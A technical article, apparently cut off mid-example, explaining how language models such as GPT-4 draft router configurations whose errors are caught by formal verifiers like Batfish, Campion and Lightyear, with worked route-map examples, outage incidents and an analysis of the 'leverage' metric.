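# Language models that write router configurations, with formal verifiers checking the result

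## Router configurations and the programs that check them

A router configuration is a text file that sets which neighbours a router talks to, which routes it accepts from them and how it forwards traffic. Every router has its own file, and the files have to work together. The largest network analysed in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) had 2,735 devices and about 8.7 million lines of configuration. Engineers write this text by hand or generate it with scripts. Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models draft it and used a verifier to check the drafts. A verifier is a program that uses a model of how routers behave to check whether configurations satisfy a stated property. If a draft fails, the verifier's output goes back to the language model, which tries again. Some people who work on AI safety propose,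 under the name guaranteed-safe AI, that an AI system's output should take effect only after a separate program has proved that it meets a specification. Router configuration is relevant to them because something close to this already runs there.

### From configuration to forwarding

Routers forward packets by destination address, grouping addresses into blocks called prefixes. The prefix 203.0.113.0/24, for example, covers the 256 addresses whose first 24 bits match 203.0.113. A router's forwarding table lists the next router or outgoing link for each prefix. The data plane is the forwarding behaviour that these tables produce, and the control plane is the set of protocols that compute them. Most lines of a configuration act on the control plane, so they affect forwarding indirectly. A line changes what one router computes and announces, and the changed announcement then changes what other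 routers compute.

Within a single organisation's network, an internal protocol, often OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), determines the paths that traffic takes. The configuration gives each link a cost. Under the OSPF standard (RFC Editor, 1998), every router holds an identical database of the network's topology and uses it to calculate a tree of shortest paths. If two paths have the same total cost, a router can use both.

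Organisations exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each participating network, or autonomous system, has a number. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) defines a route as a set of destinations, given by a prefix, and the attributes of a path to them, such as the list of autonomous systems along it. A BGP router receives routes from its neighbours, applies its import policy, selects the best route for each prefix, and passes that route to the other neighbours its export policy allows.

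BGP selects a route by applying tie-breakers in a fixed order. FRRouting's *BGP*, part of the manual for an open-source router program, lists local preference well before path length. Local preference is a number set in the operator's own configuration, so one line can override any difference in path length. The internal cost of reaching the network's exit comes later in the order. Changing an OSPF link cost can therefore move traffic to a different neighbouring organisation, even with no change to the BGP settings.

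### A route map, line by line

Operators write much of their policy in route maps. A route map is an ordered list of rules, called stanzas, that accepts, rejects or changes route announcements. *LIGHTYEAR* (Tang, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) uses an example that recurs throughout this field. A network has its own customer and connects to two internet providers, ISP1 and ISP2. Its operator wants to carry the customer's traffic but not traffic between the two providers, so the network must never send ISP2 the routes it learns from ISP1.

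The common solution uses communities, which are 32-bit labels attached to BGP routes. The router facing ISP1 puts the label 100:1 on every route it receives there, and the router facing ISP2 refuses to export any route that has the label. In FRRouting's syntax, and with a customer who owns 203.0.113.0/24, the file of the router facing ISP2 could contain these lines:

```
router bgp 64500
 neighbor 192.0.2.2 remote-as 64502
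 neighbor 192.0.2.2 route-map TO-ISP2 out
!
ip prefix-list CUSTOMER seq 5 permit 203.0.113.0/24
bgp community-list standard FROM-ISP1 permit 100:1
!
route-map TO-ISP2 deny 10
 match community FROM-ISP1
route-map TO-ISP2 permit 20
 match ip address prefix-list CUSTOMER
 set metric 50
```

The opening lines start BGP, identify ISP2's router and apply the route map to all routes sent to it. Two named lists follow, one of prefixes and one of communities, and then the two stanzas. FRRouting's *Route Maps* describes how the router processes the stanzas. The router checks them in numerical order. At the first one whose conditions match, it permits or denies the route and stops, unless the stanza contains a command to continue. A stanza with no conditions matches every route. A route that matches no stanza is denied by default.

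The customer's own announcement of 203.0.113.0/24 arrives without a label, so it does not match stanza 10. The router moves on to stanza 20, where the prefix is on the list, sets the metric to 50 (a hint to ISP2 about which of several entrances to prefer), and sends the route. If the customer also buys service from ISP1, the router's best route for 203.0.113.0/24 might come through ISP1. That route would have the label 100:1, so stanza 10 would reject it before the router reached stanza 20. If someone swapped the numbers 10 and 20 without changing the conditions or actions, the prefix would match first and the network would offer ISP2 a path through ISP1.

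Access control lists (ACLs) apply the same logic to packets. Cisco's *About Route Maps* describes both ACLs and route maps as lists that the router scans in order until the first match. Every ACL ends in an implicit deny.

### What one wrong line can do

On 22 January 2026 the internet company Cloudflare removed a line from a set of export rules on a router in Miami. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) shows the change. The line had limited the rules to the prefixes of a data centre in Bogotá, which the router no longer needed to announce, much as the prefix-list line limits stanza 20 above. Removing it left the condition "route-type internal", which in Juniper's router software covers every route learned from the network's other routers. The router began to announce all the IPv6 prefixes that Cloudflare passes around internally, including routes to Meta,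 and other networks sent their traffic to Miami. The link to Atlanta became congested, and Cloudflare's firewall filters discarded about 12 gigabits per second at the peak. An operator reversed the change by hand after 25 minutes.

On 8 July 2022, staff at the Canadian telecom operator Rogers deleted a policy filter while cleaning up the configurations of its distribution routers, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). Without the filter, those routers flooded the core of the network with more routing information than the core routers could process, and the core crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls, in an outage that lasted about 26 hours. The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Because the earlier phases had gone well, an algorithm had lowered the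 risk rating from high to low, which waived laboratory testing.

The routers accepted both edited files. Nothing was wrong with the text as text.

### How Batfish works

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) introduced Batfish, an open-source tool for finding errors like these before a configuration reaches a live router. Most of the experiments with language models use it. The paper's example network, based on a large university's, includes three routers called n1, n2 and n3. A customer connects to n1 and n2, and a private network, 10.0.0.0/24, is attached to n2. Router n3 connects to an outside provider. To keep the provider's traffic away from the private network, n3's configuration discards any packet for 10.0.0.0/24.

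Batfish starts by parsing each file in a folder of router configurations into a syntax tree. According to Batfish's *Format of vendor and supplemental data*, the folder can contain files from different vendors, because Batfish detects each file's vendor from its contents.

The program then translates the trees into a single vendor-neutral model. Cisco's route-maps and access-lists do similar jobs to Juniper's policy-statements and firewall-filters, despite different names and grammar, and Halperin (2019), one of Batfish's developers, shows that the program converts them all to the same structure. In the original version, a link cost of 500 on interface I of router N became the logical fact OspfCost(N, I, 500). The current version stores this information in ordinary Java objects because the logic engine was too slow for large networks and didn't let the developers control the order of computation.

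Batfish then computes the routes. To do this, it needs what Fogel and colleagues call an environment, which specifies which links are up and which routes the outside neighbours announce. Each simulated router collects new routes from its neighbours, subject to the sender's export policy and the receiver's import policy, and merges them into its own table. This repeats until the tables stop changing. Internal protocols settle before BGP starts because BGP's choices depend on internal costs. Batfish then builds the forwarding tables from the final routes. In the example, n2 and n3 both announce 10.0.0.0/24 to n1 at a cost of 10, so n1 has two equally good paths and divides the traffic between them.

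A user can now query the network, for instance about which packets that enter at A will arrive at B. Batfish builds a graph of the possible paths and labels each edge with the set of packets that the forwarding tables and ACLs let through. It starts with all packets of interest at A and pushes the set along the edges, removing the packets that each edge blocks, until no set grows any further. It stores the sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact form for logical formulas over the bits of a packet header, so the answer covers every possible header without sampling. If a queried property fails, Batfish returns a concrete packet as a counterexample, with the routes and ACL entries it met on its way. In the example network, where each configuration line involved looks sensible on its own, Batfish reports that packets from n1 to 10.0.0.0/24 arrive if they go through n2 but are lost if they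 go through n3.

These checks are fast enough to run on every draft a language model writes. For the network of 2,735 devices, with nearly 16 million routes, Brown and colleagues could load the files, compute the forwarding tables and run 100 reachability queries in five minutes on a laptop.

### Three kinds of check

"The configuration passed" can mean quite different things, depending on what the checker covered.

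The weakest claim a checker can verify about a configuration is that its syntax is correct. A parser catches misspelt commands and Cisco phrases in a Juniper file. Simple consistency checks are at about the same level. Without computing any routes, they find errors such as a neighbour that refers to an undefined route map, or two interfaces with the same address. Brown and colleagues point out that such errors are far easier to locate with these checks than from a misrouted packet. But a syntax check cannot detect the swapped stanzas in the route map above.

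A stronger claim concerns how the network behaves in one computed state, and Batfish's forwarding queries check claims of this kind. They cover all packets, but only for one set of working links and one set of outside announcements. Fogel and colleagues planted a second error in their example to show why this matters. The customer owns two prefixes, and n2's list of acceptable announcements omits one of them, 3.3.3.0/24. With every link up, traffic for that prefix travels through n1 and a reachability query passes. If n1 or its link to the customer fails, the prefix becomes unreachable, although n2 still has a working connection. Batfish can find the error by recomputing the routes with n1 or that link switched off, and its developers built in a check for such cases. Checking every possible environment this way is impractical, because forty links alone have about a trillion combinations of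 up and down, and the neighbours' possible announcements add more. Batfish's public code repository describes the tool as able to "guarantee the correctness" of configurations, but for a forwarding query the guarantee covers only the environment the user supplied.

The strongest claim is a proof over all routes, or all failures, within a model. Batfish has a symbolic engine that can do this for a single route map or ACL. For whole networks there are other verifiers. Among the earlier tools in the comparison by Tang and colleagues, only one, Minesweeper, covers both arbitrary outside announcements and failures, and it does not scale to very large networks. Their own tool, Lightyear, gets around this by splitting the proof into local pieces. For the two-provider example the user supplies an invariant that should hold for every route r inside the network:

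FromISP1(r) ⇒ 100:1 ∈ Comm(r)

In words, any route that came from ISP1 has the label 100:1 among its communities. A constraint solver then checks individual filters to prove that the import filter facing ISP1 attaches the label to every route, that no other filter in the network strips it, and that the export filter facing ISP2 drops every route that has it. Together these facts imply that no route from ISP1 reaches ISP2, whatever the neighbours announce and whichever links fail. People forget the condition about stripping, which a route map can break by rewriting communities for an unrelated purpose.

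The drawback is that somebody has to write the invariants, though Tang and colleagues found that a few simple ones were enough for a well-structured network. Lightyear had run for six months on a cloud provider's network with hundreds of routers when they reported on it. Its guarantee is also narrower for properties that require something to arrive, because no configuration can deliver the customer's route to ISP2 after the only path has failed.

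A proof of this kind still applies only to a model of the network, and real router software can behave differently from any such model. Many verifiers use what *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) calls the stable routing model, in which routers exchange messages and each selects its best route.

### The loop, and why it needs a specification

In *Neural language models for network configuration*, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2022) called generating configurations a "moonshot", because a model that is 99.9% correct still leaves 100 bugs in 100,000 lines, and argued that extremely reliable verification had to come first. Later researchers took this advice fairly literally, starting with the first experiments in 2023. They built a loop in which a person describes what the network should do, a language model drafts a configuration, and a verifier checks the draft. If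 the verifier finds an error or a counterexample, a small program describes it in words and adds the description to the model's next input, and the model writes a new draft. The loop stops when the checks pass, after a set number of rounds, or when a person takes over.

The verifier can determine what a draft does but not what the operator wanted, because that is not in the files. Cloudflare's faulty export rule would be correct in a network whose operator intended to announce its internal routes. It is an error only if it violates a requirement such as "routes from one peer never go to another peer or to a provider". A requirement written in a form a machine can check is a specification. Batfish has built-in checks for a few properties that suit nearly every network, for example that all packets of a flow have the same outcome on every path, but someone has to write down the other requirements.

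English is poorly suited to specifying network behavior. Brown and colleagues count four readings of "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts", depending on whether it means all or some hosts on each side. A specification can also demand too much. They found correctly configured networks that failed the property "host A should reach service B" because, read strictly, it includes packets with a forged source address, which the access switch should drop. An engineer would dismiss this counterexample and narrow the query, but an automatic loop sends it to the language model as a fault to repair, and a draft that lets the forged packets through will pass the check.

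## Correcting a translation between router vendors

Operators commonly need to translate a router configuration from one vendor's format to another's. When an operator replaces a Cisco router with a Juniper one, the new router should behave as the old one did, so the old configuration file serves as the specification for the new one. In February and March 2023, Mondal, Tang and colleagues used this task to test whether GPT-4 could produce correct configurations if verifiers checked its drafts (*What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, 2023).

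People find these translations difficult too. Tang, Kakarla and colleagues (2021) describe a cloud provider that replaces one vendor's routers with another's several times a month. Its engineers rewrote each configuration by hand and had made many critical errors. The paper's program, *Campion*, compares two router configurations and lists the differences in their behaviour. When the engineers ran it on more than 30 planned replacements, it found four mistakes: one wrong community number and three wrong local preferences. One of the wrong preferences, on a route reflector (a router that passes BGP routes on to others in its network), would have caused a severe outage.

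### An inner loop without the human

When a person writes a program with a language model, the person usually checks each draft and types the corrections. Mondal and colleagues propose verified prompt programming, in which a verifier does most of the checking and correcting.

The cycle of draft, check and correction runs automatically as a fast inner loop. A slow outer loop includes a person, who receives the draft when the checks pass or when the inner loop runs out of attempts or time. If errors remain, the person types a correction and the inner loop starts again.

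Verifier output is often cryptic, so a script that Mondal and colleagues call a humanizer rephrases it as a prompt for GPT-4. The humanizer is a simple Python program with a template for each type of error, which it fills in with details such as a prefix or the name of a route map. It doesn't use a language model, so the prompt reports only what the verifier found, though it can still omit something GPT-4 needs to make the repair.

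Two programs check the draft. Batfish parses it and lists the lines that are not valid Juniper syntax. Once the draft parses, Campion compares it with the Cisco original.

### How Campion compares two routers

Campion starts from the vendor-neutral model that Batfish builds. It pairs up the parts of the two configurations that do the same job, such as the route maps that each router applies to the same neighbour, and compares the parts in each pair. Link costs and static routes (routes the operator enters by hand) are simple to compare, because two such settings are interchangeable in every configuration only if they are identical. Route maps and ACLs need more work, since two lists with different structures can have the same effect.

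Tang and colleagues illustrate the method with two route maps from a university's core routers, one Cisco and one Juniper, which the operators intended to be equivalent. Each has three rules. The first rejects routes whose prefix is on a list called NETS, the next rejects routes with a community from a list called COMM, and the last accepts everything else and sets the local preference to 30. Campion sorts all possible route announcements into classes according to the rule that decides them, which gives three classes per router. It then goes through the nine combinations of a Cisco class C and a Juniper class J, and reports a difference whenever

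C ∩ J ≠ ∅ and action(C) ≠ action(J)

At least one route belongs to both classes, and the two routers treat it differently. Campion also lists the affected prefixes and the lines in both configuration files that cause the difference.

An equivalence check found two differences between the Cisco and Juniper configurations. The Cisco version of NETS covers 10.9.0.0/16 and every longer prefix inside it, but the Juniper version covers only the /16 itself, so the Cisco router rejects 10.9.1.0/24 and the Juniper router accepts it. The Cisco version of COMM matches a route that has either of two labels, while the Juniper version requires both. The operators had missed these errors for about three years. They traced the second one to a page of Juniper documentation that they had followed by mistake. They agreed that something was wrong with the prefix list but did not know which router was right,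 and an equivalence check cannot determine that. A perfect translation will also reproduce any error in the original file.

If Campion finds no difference in any pair, the two routers have the same routing behaviour. Tang and colleagues prove this without simulating BGP or OSPF, since both routers run the same protocols on equivalent settings. The result holds for any routes the neighbours announce, but it assumes that the files use only features Campion supports. Campion can also report differences that have no effect, because it checks each pair in isolation. In the university's network it flagged a Cisco router for not passing communities on to certain neighbours, but the core routers didn't attach any communities. Tang and colleagues think such reports are still useful because a later change elsewhere could make the difference matter, but an automatic loop has to use prompts on them even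 when they have no effect.

### Four types of error and their prompts

Mondal and colleagues gave GPT-4 a Cisco configuration from Batfish's public examples and asked for an equivalent Juniper one. The file was short enough for GPT-4's input limit at the time, but it used BGP, OSPF, prefix lists and route maps. They compared the two configurations only on routing and forwarding, and ignored other settings such as time servers.

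They sorted the errors into four types, each with its own template in the humanizer. The sample prompts below are paraphrases.

| Type of error | What the checker finds | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | Batfish cannot parse a line | There is a syntax error in `policy-options prefix-list our-networks 1.2.3.0/24-32` |
| Structural mismatch | Campion finds a component in only one of the two files | The original has an import route map for BGP neighbour 2.3.4.5, and the translation has none |
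| Attribute difference | Campion finds two different values for the same setting | The original sets the OSPF cost of Loopback0 to 1, and the translation sets the cost of the corresponding link, lo0.0, to 0 |
| Policy behaviour difference | Campion finds routes that the two files treat differently | For prefix 1.2.3.0/25, the export policy to_provider accepts the route in the original and rejects it in the translation |

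Syntax errors and structural mismatches have to be corrected first because they can hide the other two types of error. For example, if the translation omits a neighbour, it has no policy for that neighbour to compare with the original.

The last template loses information. Campion can list every prefix that the two files treat differently, but Mondal and colleagues found it hard to describe such a set in a sentence, so the humanizer gives only one example.

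### The errors that generated prompts did not fix

Eight errors turned up in the drafts at one point or another. Generated prompts were enough for six of them.

| Error in the translation | Type | Fixed by a generated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Missing local AS number for BGP neighbours | Syntax | Yes |
| Invalid syntax for prefix lists | Syntax | Yes |
| Missing or extra BGP route policy | Structural | Yes |
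| Different OSPF link cost | Attribute | Yes |
| Different OSPF passive-interface setting | Attribute | Yes |
| Wrong BGP metric | Policy | Yes |
| Different prefix lengths matched | Policy | No |
| Different redistribution into BGP | Policy | No |

When a link cost is wrong, the prompt contains the correct number, and GPT-4 only has to copy it into the right place. The last two errors in the table are harder to fix because the prompt describes an effect on one route, and the repair requires a Juniper construction that has no direct counterpart in the Cisco file.

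The prefix-length error comes from a prefix list in the original, named our-networks, with the rule `permit 1.2.3.0/24 ge 24`. "ge 24" means "length greater than or equal to 24", so the rule matches 1.2.3.0/24 and every longer prefix inside it, from the two of length 25 to the 256 single addresses of length 32.

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 2⁹ − 1 = 511

GPT-4 usually left out "ge 24", so the list in its translation matched one prefix instead of 511. The result is valid Juniper syntax, looks like a faithful copy, and would pass a test that announced only 1.2.3.0/24. In the sample prompt, a difference of this kind means that the old router announces 1.2.3.0/25 to the provider and the new one does not.

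When the generated prompt pointed out the difference, GPT-4 sometimes replied with this:

```
prefix-list our-networks { 1.2.3.0/24-32; }
```

The range "24-32" expresses the right idea, but Juniper's prefix lists don't support that notation. Juniper puts the length condition in the policy that uses the list, for example with the keyword `orlonger`. GPT-4 had replaced a policy error with a syntax error, and the draft went back to Batfish. In their July 2023 preprint, Mondal and colleagues report that GPT-4 eventually found a correct translation after being told about the syntax error. The published version omits that sentence, and both versions list the error as one that generated prompts did not fix. The configurations of the university's two core routers also differed in which prefix lengths they matched, so this kind of problem is not unique to language models.

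The other persistent error involved redistribution, or passing routes from one protocol into another, such as from OSPF into BGP. A Cisco configuration uses a separate route map to control which outside routes enter BGP. Juniper typically controls this in the same policy that determines what the router announces to its BGP neighbours. If a model translates a Cisco export route map rule by rule, each rule can look right, but the Juniper policy will also apply to OSPF routes that the Cisco router never let into BGP. This caused the translation to announce extra routes, which Campion detected. Adding the condition "from bgp" in several places fixed the error by limiting the rules to routes already in BGP.

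GPT-4 usually changed nothing when it received the generated prompt for this error, but it fixed the problem once a person asked it to add "from bgp" conditions to the routing policies. Mondal and colleagues do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that the template includes a prefix, the policy's name and the two actions, but not the protocol the route came from. Only the protocol distinguishes the routes the policy should accept from those it should reject. The person who wrote the hint had already diagnosed the error, and GPT-4 only had to make the edit. A humanizer with a template for this case could presumably have produced the same hint, so which errors need a person depends partly on how much work goes into the templates.

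GPT-4 could also introduce a new error while fixing another, and it sometimes brought back an error it had already fixed. The experimenters therefore rechecked the entire configuration after every change, since checking only the latest repair would have missed errors that had returned. They eventually reached a translation in which neither Batfish nor Campion found any problems.

### Does leverage measure the work saved?

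To express how much the verifiers helped, Mondal and colleagues define leverage as

L = automatic prompts ÷ human prompts

In one test run, the translation took 20 automatic prompts and 2 human ones, so the leverage (the ratio of automatic to human prompts) was 10. The comparison is with a person using GPT-4 without a verifier, on the assumption that this person would have had to write each of the 20 corrections.

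The evidence behind the figure is thin because it comes from one run on one short configuration. Mondal and colleagues note in the published version that leverage can vary between runs because GPT-4's output is partly random. In the inner loop, they pasted each generated prompt into ChatGPT by hand because they had no access to GPT-4's programming interface. They had not built the complete system, which they call CoSynth. Nobody had to write the 20 generated prompts, which saved work, but the experiment did not measure anyone's time.

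Another problem is that the ratio counts all prompts equally. A human prompt such as the one about "from bgp" requires someone who understands both vendors' languages and has worked out the cause. Many of the automatic prompts replace much easier work, like noticing that a link cost is 0 when it should be 1, which an engineer could correct in the file faster than by writing a prompt. The leverage also goes up if GPT-4 reintroduces an old error, because the loop uses more automatic prompts to remove it again. Some of the 20 prompts did go to syntax errors that appeared after GPT-4 had corrected something else.

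A better model can therefore have lower leverage. If a newer model needed one automatic correction and one human prompt for the same file, its leverage would be 1, a tenth of GPT-4's, even though the person would write half as many prompts. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge this in their preprint and expect leverage to fall if a future model, "say GPT-6", produces near-perfect configurations. The number of human prompts per accepted configuration would be easier to compare across models.

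Models have already moved some way in that direction. Politis (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, gave the free versions of three chatbots a diagram of six Cisco routers in two autonomous systems, with a short request for their routing configurations. Politis entered each chatbot's first answer, uncorrected, into emulated routers. With the answer from GPT-5.3, all six routers learned every route they should have. A verifier would have had nothing to correct, so the leverage would have been zero. Gemini 3 Flash redistributed OSPF routes into BGP but not BGP routes into OSPF, so four of the six routers lacked four of the six prefixes they needed to learn. Mistral Medium 3 included no redistribution at all, among other errors, and every router lacked five of the six. Politis made one attempt per model on a small network, and the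 task was to write new configurations rather than translate old ones. Still, redistribution caused errors in both experiments, three years apart.

Mondal and colleagues argue that a verifier would be worth having even at a leverage of 1, because router configurations have to be correct. Someone who receives a flawless draft from GPT-5.3 still needs a way to confirm that it has no errors.

### Later systems with weaker checks

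Later translation systems cover more commands and more of the vendors' documentation. Their checks on behaviour are weaker than Campion's.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Configtrans*, combined a language model with constraint solving. Their system, ConfigTrans, uses hand-designed rules to translate commands that have parameters, such as an address or a process number, and the language model to translate those that don't, such as commands that switch a function on. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *INTA*, report ConfigTrans's accuracy on its own dataset of BGP and OSPF commands as 82.47% for commands with parameters and 75.50% for those without. The language model was therefore less accurate than the rules, though the comparison is loose because they translated different commands. Wei and colleagues also estimate that adding a configuration mode takes about 14 person-days, mostly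 to design rules and build tables of matching parameters.

Wei and colleagues' system, INTA, relies on manuals instead. They tested it mainly on translating configurations from Nokia to Huawei routers, whose configuration languages are organised differently. To run OSPF on a link, a Nokia configuration names the logical interface inside the OSPF section. A Huawei configuration first creates the OSPF process, then switches it on inside the section for the physical interface. These sections are called views, and a command that is valid in one can be invalid or mean something else in another. When Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4o such an example without any help, it left out the Huawei command that switches OSPF on and put other settings in the wrong view.

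INTA first has a language model divide the source file into fragments and describe the purpose, or intent, of each. It uses these descriptions to search the target router's manuals, which run to about 22,000 pages for the Huawei router. A language model then translates the fragments one at a time, with the relevant manual pages and the preceding translations in its input. A conventional program built from the manual checks that every command exists and appears in a permitted view, and INTA returns any errors to the model. Finally, a language model compares the finished translation with the original and rewrites the fragments that seem to differ. INTA keeps a rewritten version only if it has no more syntax errors than the previous one. This rule prevents one kind of regression that Mondal and colleagues saw in GPT-4, but a rewrite can still damage a correct policy.

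Wei and colleagues tested the system on 1,063 lines from 53 files. Sixteen of the files were real configurations from industry, and the rest were examples from manuals. They got the best results with the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the effect of each step with that model. The right-hand column gives the share of commands in a reference translation that also appear in the output.

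| Method | Valid command in the right view | Reference commands present |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.15% | 69.44% |
| With manual pages | 86.90% | 81.48% |
| With manual pages and syntax checker | 97.27% | 82.56% |
| Full system, with the language model's comparison | 98.15% | 84.72% |

The syntax checker raised the share of commands with correct syntax by more than ten percentage points, but the share of reference commands present by only about one. This is as expected, since a checker that reads only the translation cannot detect a missing command. It would also have missed GPT-4's omission of "ge 24". A missing reference command is not always an error, because different commands can often achieve the same thing. But the gap between 98% and 85% is a reason not to treat the 98% as the share of correct translations. The gap was wider on a second task, with 146 examples for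 Cisco and Huawei switches, where 96.50% of commands had correct syntax and 78.84% of the reference commands were present.

Campion compared behaviour in the 2023 experiment, whereas INTA uses the language model for this. Wei and colleagues list formal verification as future work, and they object to Batfish's limited coverage and the effort of extending it. To check the language model's comparisons, they had industry experts examine 12 of its reports. For DeepSeek-V3, these contained 105 judgements, of which 97 were right. The model flagged all 10 incorrect fragments, but also 8 correct ones.

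I would not put much weight on the perfect detection rate, some reader may object, but ten cases are too few to establish it.

A checker that misses a quarter of all incorrect fragments would still catch ten out of ten in about one of every 18 tests. An engineer who reads the report can dismiss the false alarms, but INTA's automatic step rewrites every fragment that the model flags, including the correct ones.

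Newer models make fewer errors, at least on simple tasks. In *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation* (2026), Menezes, Bitzki and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, write commands for Cisco, Arista and Huawei devices. The models worked from a structured description of the desired settings, not another vendor's file, and the tasks were basic, such as giving an address to an interface. Of the 667 runs that finished without technical faults, 655 (98.2%) were correct. Eleven of the 12 failures were omissions, and 11 of the 12 were on Huawei devices. DeepSeek's model was correct in every Cisco and Arista run but failed repeatedly on Huawei.

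Three smaller language models judged each result in this benchmark by vote. In 183 of the 667 runs, two of them accepted the commands while the third reported a structural error. In another 17 runs, one judge could not log in to its provider, and the software at first recorded the error message as a fault in the configuration. Menezes and colleagues found this by inspecting the files by hand. An automatic loop would have sent that message back to the model as a fault to repair.

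## Checking each router against its own local rule

When an operator replaces a router, the old configuration shows what the new one should do. A new network has no old configuration, so someone has to state what its routers should do before a verifier can check a draft. In their second experiment, in early 2023, Mondal and colleagues had GPT-4 write Cisco configurations for a small network from a description of its layout and policy.

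The network is a star. A central router, R1, connects to a customer and to several outer routers, each of which connects to a different internet provider. The no-transit policy forbids providers from reaching each other through the network, but requires that the customer and every provider can reach each other. Mondal and colleagues report seven routers in their preprint and six in the published version. The faulty route map they print concerns R1 and five provider routers, R2 to R6.

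People easily make mistakes when they describe a network's layout in prose, so a script generated the description from the number of routers. The script wrote an English version for GPT-4 and a machine-readable version of the same facts for a checker.

### One request for the whole network

Mondal and colleagues first gave GPT-4 the whole policy at once and let it choose the method. It produced one method that filtered routes by patterns in their lists of autonomous systems, and another that stopped the customer's router from advertising the providers' prefixes to the other routers. After correcting the syntax and topology errors, they gave GPT-4 a counterexample packet, as a whole-network verifier such as Minesweeper would. GPT-4 then alternated between incorrect strategies.

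A counterexample packet shows that the policy fails, but not where to repair it. Suppose a packet from the provider behind R2 reaches an address that belongs to the provider behind R3. The route to that address must have travelled the other way, through the import and export policies of R3, R1 and R2, so a new filter in any of six places would stop the packet. Some of these are bad choices because they also block legitimate traffic. For example, if R3 rejects the route on import, the customer can't reach the address either. Tang and colleagues make the same complaint about whole-network verifiers in general, because an engineer given a counterexample must still work out which router and which policy is wrong.

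### A rule for each route map

Mondal and colleagues got better results with local rules modelled on Tang and colleagues' verifier, Lightyear. Under these rules, R1 adds a label to every route it receives from a provider's router: 100:1 for routes from R2, 101:1 for routes from R3, and so on up to 104:1 for R6. When R1 sends routes to R2, it drops any with one of the other four labels, and it filters routes to R3 through R6 the same way. GPT-4 wrote each router's configuration from a separate prompt containing that router's rule.

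Local rules are useful only if together they guarantee the policy. Lightyear's user assigns a set of permitted routes to every location, meaning each router and each direction of each link. If I(X) is the set for location X, Lightyear checks two conditions for a link from router A to router B:

r ∈ I(A) ⇒ Export(r) is rejected or Export(r) ∈ I(A→B)

r ∈ I(A→B) ⇒ Import(r) is rejected or Import(r) ∈ I(B)

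A further check covers routes that a router creates itself. Links from outside neighbours have no restriction, because a neighbour can announce anything.

If every check passes, no forbidden route can appear anywhere. Suppose one did, and consider the first. The router where it appeared did not create it, because the check on created routes passed. The route must therefore have come through a filter from a location where it was still permitted. But the check on that filter proved that permitted routes either stay permitted or get rejected, so the route could not have become forbidden there.

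For the star, I(R1) contains the routes labeled with the provider they came from, and I(R1→R2) contains only routes that did not come from any of the other four providers. BGP messages have no field for "came from the provider behind R3", so Lightyear adds an imaginary field, called a ghost attribute, to its model. The import filter sets it when the route enters, and it has no effect on routing. If R1's import map fails to label some route from R3, the check on that map fails and returns the route. The failed check identifies which route map the language model needs to change.

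By the same argument, the guarantee still holds when there are failures, because a broken link can prevent a route from arriving or make a router choose another route, but it cannot get a route past a filter that rejects it. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of links, and after an edit Lightyear needs to repeat only the checks for the router that changed.

None of this shows that the customer can reach anyone, since a network that drops every route also satisfies the ban on transit. To prove that the customer's route arrives, Lightyear requires the user to specify a path, then checks that each filter along it accepts the route. It also checks that no other route for the same prefix can displace the customer's route and then fail a later filter. If a customer sends a route that already has the label 100:1, the exit filter will drop it as if it had come from a provider,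 so the router facing the customer has to remove the label or refuse the route.

The local rules that Mondal and colleagues describe cover only the ban on transit. To check the whole policy, they simulated the finished network in Batfish. The simulation can reveal that the customer is cut off, but only for the set of announcements simulated. They note that Lightyear's proof technique could have replaced the simulation.

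### Checking a draft

Batfish parsed each draft for syntax errors, as it had in the translation experiment. Mondal and colleagues then added a topology checker, a Python program that compares the interfaces, BGP neighbours and announced networks in a draft with the machine-readable description. The checker reports a wrong address together with the right one, for example "Expected 2.0.0.1, found 2.0.0.2". It also reports neighbours that the draft omits, neighbours that don't exist, and networks that R1 announces but isn't connected to. Omitted neighbours matter because a router that exchanges no routes with a provider cannot break the ban on transit, so a check of that rule alone would accept the draft.

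For the routing policy they used a Batfish query called searchRoutePolicies. Batfish's *Analyzing BGP Route Policies* explains it with a route map that should reject private addresses. The user asks for any announcement of a private prefix that the route map permits. A result is a bug, and an empty answer means that no such announcement exists, because the query covers every possible behaviour of the route map. For the star, one such query asks for a route r with

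101:1 ∈ Comm(r) and action(r) = permit

in the route map that R1 applies to routes it sends to R2. If Batfish finds one, the humanizer tells GPT-4 that the route map permits routes with this label and should deny them.

Some mistakes were so common that Mondal and colleagues put instructions against them at the start of every chat.

| What GPT-4 tended to write | Standing instruction |
|---|---|
| Commands for an engineer to type at the router's prompt | Write a configuration file |
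| Words such as `exit`, `end`, `write` and `conf t`, sometimes in the wrong place | Leave these words out |
| `match community 100:1` | Define a community list that contains the label, and match the list |
| `set community 100:1` | Add the keyword `additive` |

The last of these is the most dangerous because the line is valid. Without `additive`, it replaces all the labels on a route with 100:1. GPT-4 wrote it this way even when prompted to "add" a community. In the star, this erases any labels the provider had attached. In a larger network, a labelled route may pass through another such route map on its way out, which would erase the label that the exit filter matches. Lightyear's checks rule out this stripping.

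In one run, GPT-4 reached a verified set of configurations after 12 automatic prompts and 2 human ones, a leverage of 6. Two kinds of error needed a human prompt. Commands that attach a route map to a neighbour have to go inside the `router bgp` block, but GPT-4 sometimes put them outside it. Batfish reported a syntax error, but its message didn't give GPT-4 enough information to move the line. The other error was in the logic of a route map.

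### Four labels in one stanza

GPT-4 added the right labels to incoming routes. For the routes that R1 sends to R2, it wrote a filter that Mondal and colleagues print in their preprint. With descriptive names in place of the original ones, it looks like this:

```
ip community-list standard FROM-R3 permit 101:1
ip community-list standard FROM-R4 permit 102:1
ip community-list standard FROM-R5 permit 103:1
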